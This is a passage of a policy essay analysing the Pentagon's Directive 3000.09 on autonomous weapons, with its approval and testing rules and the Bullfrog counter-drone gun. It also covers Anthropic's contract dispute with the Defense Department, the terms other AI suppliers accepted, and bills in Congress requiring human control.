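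None of this requires a person in the loop for each engagement, and the directive never uses the phrase "in the loop." It sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Lawfare notes that the directive bans no particular type of weapon and only determines which ones need an extra review. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled that campaigners seemed to imagine killer robots in the Pentagon's basement, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

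The confusion persists. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if being in the loop means approving each use of force, and true only in James Baker's very broad sense, in which someone always decides to deploy the machine.

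The directive's more specific requirements come close to the bounded-run reading. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what they have to do, what the system will do, and how to switch functions on and off.

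But the directive doesn't set a maximum time or area. The officer in the Harpy's blind launch set a time and an area, so that launch would satisfy this wording. It would still probably break the law of war, which the directive also requires operators to obey.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

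Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. These are intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects as targets. Non-lethal force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming, is also exempt.

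The table applies these rules to the kinds of system discussed so far, as if US forces were proposing to field each of them.

| System and use | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A missile fired at a radar its operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| A supervised Phalanx firing automatically at missiles to defend its ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed |
| A loitering munition looking for any radar of one type | Autonomous | Needed twice |
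| A supervised gun that selects people by itself | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed twice |
| A program that only proposes targets | Probably not a weapon system | The directive doesn't apply |

The last row shows the largest gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data and selects targets. That would bring programs such as Maven under the directive. The directive also leaves out mines and cyber weapons.

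*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a harder case on the border between categories. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. It is safest to assume they aren't, because nobody has checked where the tanks went or who is near them. The drones should then request operator input or stop, as the directive already requires of a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended.

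The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* covers notifying Congress of such waivers.

### What the tests must show

All of these weapons must go through testing and a legal review, including those exempt from senior approval. Testers must examine the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that uses AI. If developers later change the software, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened important safety features. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the surroundings can also require a new senior review.

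The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for developers to minimize failures, but defines this as reducing wrongful engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum reliability standards. An outsider therefore learns little from the fact that a system passed without knowing the error rate it had to meet. One wrong engagement in 10,000 cycles might be acceptable if the system runs for 20 minutes but unacceptable if it runs for a day.

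### Why the wording is vague, and whether it should be

The vagueness of "appropriate" is deliberate. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. The official in War on the Rocks adds a military reason: jamming in Ukraine has shown how easily an enemy can cut off a remotely piloted weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives competition as another reason, since the United States may feel compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

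Human Rights Watch (2023) replied that the revision missed a chance to clarify the ambiguities of the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association complained that the department had again failed to explain what "appropriate levels" means. The government can fairly answer that no single level suits every weapon, but the directive could still set a minimum. It could, for instance, require for every weapon that someone have enough recent information about the area to judge who might be harmed.

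Secrecy makes the vagueness worse. If the department published its decisions, outsiders could learn from them what "appropriate" means in practice, as lawyers learn the meaning of "reasonable" from court cases. But officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that they still disclosed little. The department could publish its reasoning without the details of the weapon.

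The 2026 order has drawn criticism for its haste. In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. The Patriot shootdowns make his question a serious one. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But the military wanted reliable Patriots too, and nobody had fixed the identification system that exercises had shown to be faulty.

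### The Bullfrog

The Bullfrog is a robotic mount, made by the American company Allen Control Systems, that finds and follows a drone and aims a machine gun at it. It is a useful test of the directive because it is cheap, new and easy to reconfigure. In July 2026 the company announced that the Marine Corps had chosen it for L-MADIS, a counter-drone system carried on two vehicles (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*). The Army and Navy already use the Bullfrog.

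Much of the appeal is the low cost. The company says the Bullfrog costs as little as $10 per kill, while an interceptor used to shoot down a $35,000 Iranian Shahed drone can cost about $4 million.

In 2024, Wired reported that a person had to authorize the Bullfrog to fire, though its maker said it could operate fully autonomously if the government wanted. When a person must authorize firing, the software finds, tracks and aims at the target, and the operator decides only whether to shoot. The July announcement, as Sampson reported it, left open whether the Marines will use the gun this way.

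If an operator has to select each target and the gun has no automatic mode, it is semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior approval under the directive. If it fires at drones by itself while an operator supervises, it probably falls under the exemption for defending crewed vehicles. The Marines could therefore move the operator from in the loop to on the loop without asking the three senior officials, although they would still have to test the new mode.

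There is a case for an automatic mode. The gun's maximum effective range is nearly half a mile, which a drone flying at 40 meters a second covers in about 20 seconds. An operator could approve one shot in that time, but ten drones arriving together would leave only two seconds for each. Bullets that miss also travel well beyond half a mile, so before switching on an automatic mode, somebody has to consider who is beyond the drones and limit the directions in which the gun may fire.

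The exemption disappears if the gun selects people. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that the Bullfrog can do this even though its maker markets it against drones. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. The rule is right, but on a weapon like this the difference between a permitted use and a forbidden one may be a software setting. The Marine Corps could make the rule much stronger by buying a version in which operators can't enable automatic fire at people.

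Officials are also under pressure to approve counter-drone weapons quickly. In a memo dated November 5, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use one as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo still sends completed legal reviews to the department's lawyers. Recording the risks of delay is reasonable, since drones have killed soldiers while officials hesitated. But officials should record the risks of approving a weapon too early just as carefully, or they will learn that they only have to explain delays and refusals.

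### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

The department wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite or waive it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wanted a limit that the department couldn't change by itself. The military was already using Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

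Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a statement on February 26, 2026. He said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defense. He also offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable.

This limit was narrow. Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. The limit would not have stopped officers from using Claude to find points of interest for their approval, as they reportedly did in Iran.

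The government refused any restrictions and wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, although Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use that Anthropic wanted to rule out. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could decide how the military used Claude than about what the military would do with it in the near future.

At the end of February, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation is much harsher than ending a contract because it can also restrict other defense contractors' use of the company's products. The department based its action on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

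In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

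The two rulings conflict less than they appear to because the courts applied different laws. The law in the California case defines supply-chain risk by what "an adversary" might do to a system. The law in the appeals case refers to "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026)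 and *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) both connect the memorandum to the dispute with Anthropic.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day of Hegseth's announcement and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the agreement, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

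The effect of OpenAI's clause depends entirely on what the other rules require, though on a quick reading it sounds like Anthropic's limit. The department's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a person to control each engagement. If officials approve a fully autonomous weapon under the directive, it is hard to see which rule would trigger the clause.

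Two features of the agreement might matter more. It names the 2023 version of the directive, and OpenAI says those standards will continue to apply to its models even if the department later loosens its policy. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud, with its own safety systems, and not for installation on weapons. A drone could use a model in a distant data center only while its radio link worked, so this restricts some autonomous weapons but doesn't rule them out.

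Google's terms, which The Information reported in April 2026, permit any lawful government purpose. The terms also state that the system isn't intended, and shouldn't be used, for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Elon Musk's xAI accepted lawful use in general, according to press reports in February 2026.

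| Supplier | Term on autonomous weapons | What determines whether a use is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (sought, not agreed) | No fully autonomous weapons | The contract itself |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of weapons where other rules require human control | Law and the department's policy |
| Google (as reported) | Should not be used without appropriate human oversight and control | The government's view of "appropriate" |
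| xAI (as reported) | Any lawful use | Law |

Only Anthropic's term would have forbidden something that US law and policy allow. The others mostly restate duties the government already has. Restating them still has some value if a company can end the contract when the government breaches them, but the company must first learn of the breach, and much of the relevant use is classified.

### Whether a supplier should set such limits

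The best argument for Anthropic's position is that a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can tell an air force how fast its plane can safely fly without seeming to command the air force. Language models can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and a general who has seen one perform well in an office may not realize that this is little evidence of how well it would select targets in fog. Existing rules don't solve this problem, because the directive is vague, its application is secret, and a deputy secretary can waive the review.

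A company is also free to decide what it sells. If the government dislikes the terms, it can buy from someone else, as it did.

The best argument against letting suppliers set moral conditions is that they are not democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Amodei. If each supplier added its own conditions, an officer might have to consult several contracts before defending a base. Today's condition may be about autonomous weapons, but another company could refuse to let the military help a particular ally. The worry is strongest when a supplier can disable a model during a battle.

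That danger is real, but it comes from a supplier's technical control over the system, and the department can agree to limits on use without giving the supplier that control. It could run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, which no outsider could change, and still agree not to put the model in a fully autonomous weapon. If Anthropic interfered with an operation because it disliked the target, the government would have good reason to treat the company as a risk, but asking for a contract term before the sale is different. The appeals court's reasoning about a company's influence over its models also seems to apply to other suppliers that update or filter theirs, including those that accepted the government's terms.

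The government was entitled to refuse Anthropic's condition and buy from another company. The designation is much harder to defend, because it punishes a company for its terms and discourages others from warning that a product isn't ready. A better contract would have let the limit lapse once independent testers showed that a particular weapon's error rate was low enough in the conditions where it would operate. This would have answered Amodei's stated objection without giving the company a permanent veto.

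Even so, contracts are a poor substitute for law. Anthropic's refusal didn't restrict the military's use of a competitor's model, or of a simple recognition program on a cheap computer, which is all the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia needed.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed requiring human control by statute. A statute would apply to every supplier's products, and the defense secretary couldn't rewrite it. Horowitz, despite his confidence in the military, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by establishing in law that humans are central to decisions about force.

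| Bill | What it would require | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Human authorization before an autonomous weapon kills | Introduced in the Senate, March 17, 2026 |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | A designated commander with ultimate authority, and records of how people and programs selected targets | Introduced in the Senate, June 8, 2026 |
| Gillibrand's bill | A general bar on fully autonomous weapons, and senior approval for AI in lethal targeting | Introduced in the Senate, 2026 |
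| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs) | Human command responsibility for any use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled weapons | Introduced in the House, July 17, 2026 |
| Senate defense authorization bill for 2027 | Appropriate human judgment when AI helps plan attacks, and some of the directive's testing rules | Approved in committee, June 10, 2026 |

*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, contains the most demanding wording. It describes a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. The bill adopts the every-cycle reading if a person must authorize each killing, but it might change very little if authorizing a launch can also cover a two-hour search.

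The HALO Act would be more useful to investigators because, according to MeriTalk, it would make the department keep records of decisions and target selection for review after an engagement. Such records could show whether an approver spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a target. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* reports that the bill also covers programs that identify, recommend or prioritize targets, which the directive leaves out.

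Gillibrand's bill comes closest to a prohibition, though NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* notes that it allows semi-autonomous systems for missile defense. The House bill exempts missile defense too, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). These exceptions make sense where people have no time to approve each shot. But Congress would have to specify whether a gun like the Bullfrog, which shoots at drones, counts as missile defense.

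The House bill has a bigger problem because oversight alone would satisfy it. The Office of Rep. Tom Barrett's *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026) says the military will not use an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to kill deliberately unless there is either "meaningful human oversight" or a person in the loop. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would give the directive's vague phrase the force of law without clarifying it.

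The Senate defense bill has the same weakness, but it is the most likely route to a law because Congress passes a defense authorization act almost every year. The bill emphasizes human judgment while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The committee also adopted an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). Responsibility is easier to legislate than control because Congress can always designate someone to blame. If that person lacked the time or information to prevent a wrongful strike, the amendment would give the moral crumple zone a legal basis.

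The bill's testing and reporting provisions may do more good than its general principles. NOTUS reports that the bill would require the department to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share the details of its AI safety tests. Members could then ask what error rate officials had accepted, under what conditions, and over how long a period of operation.
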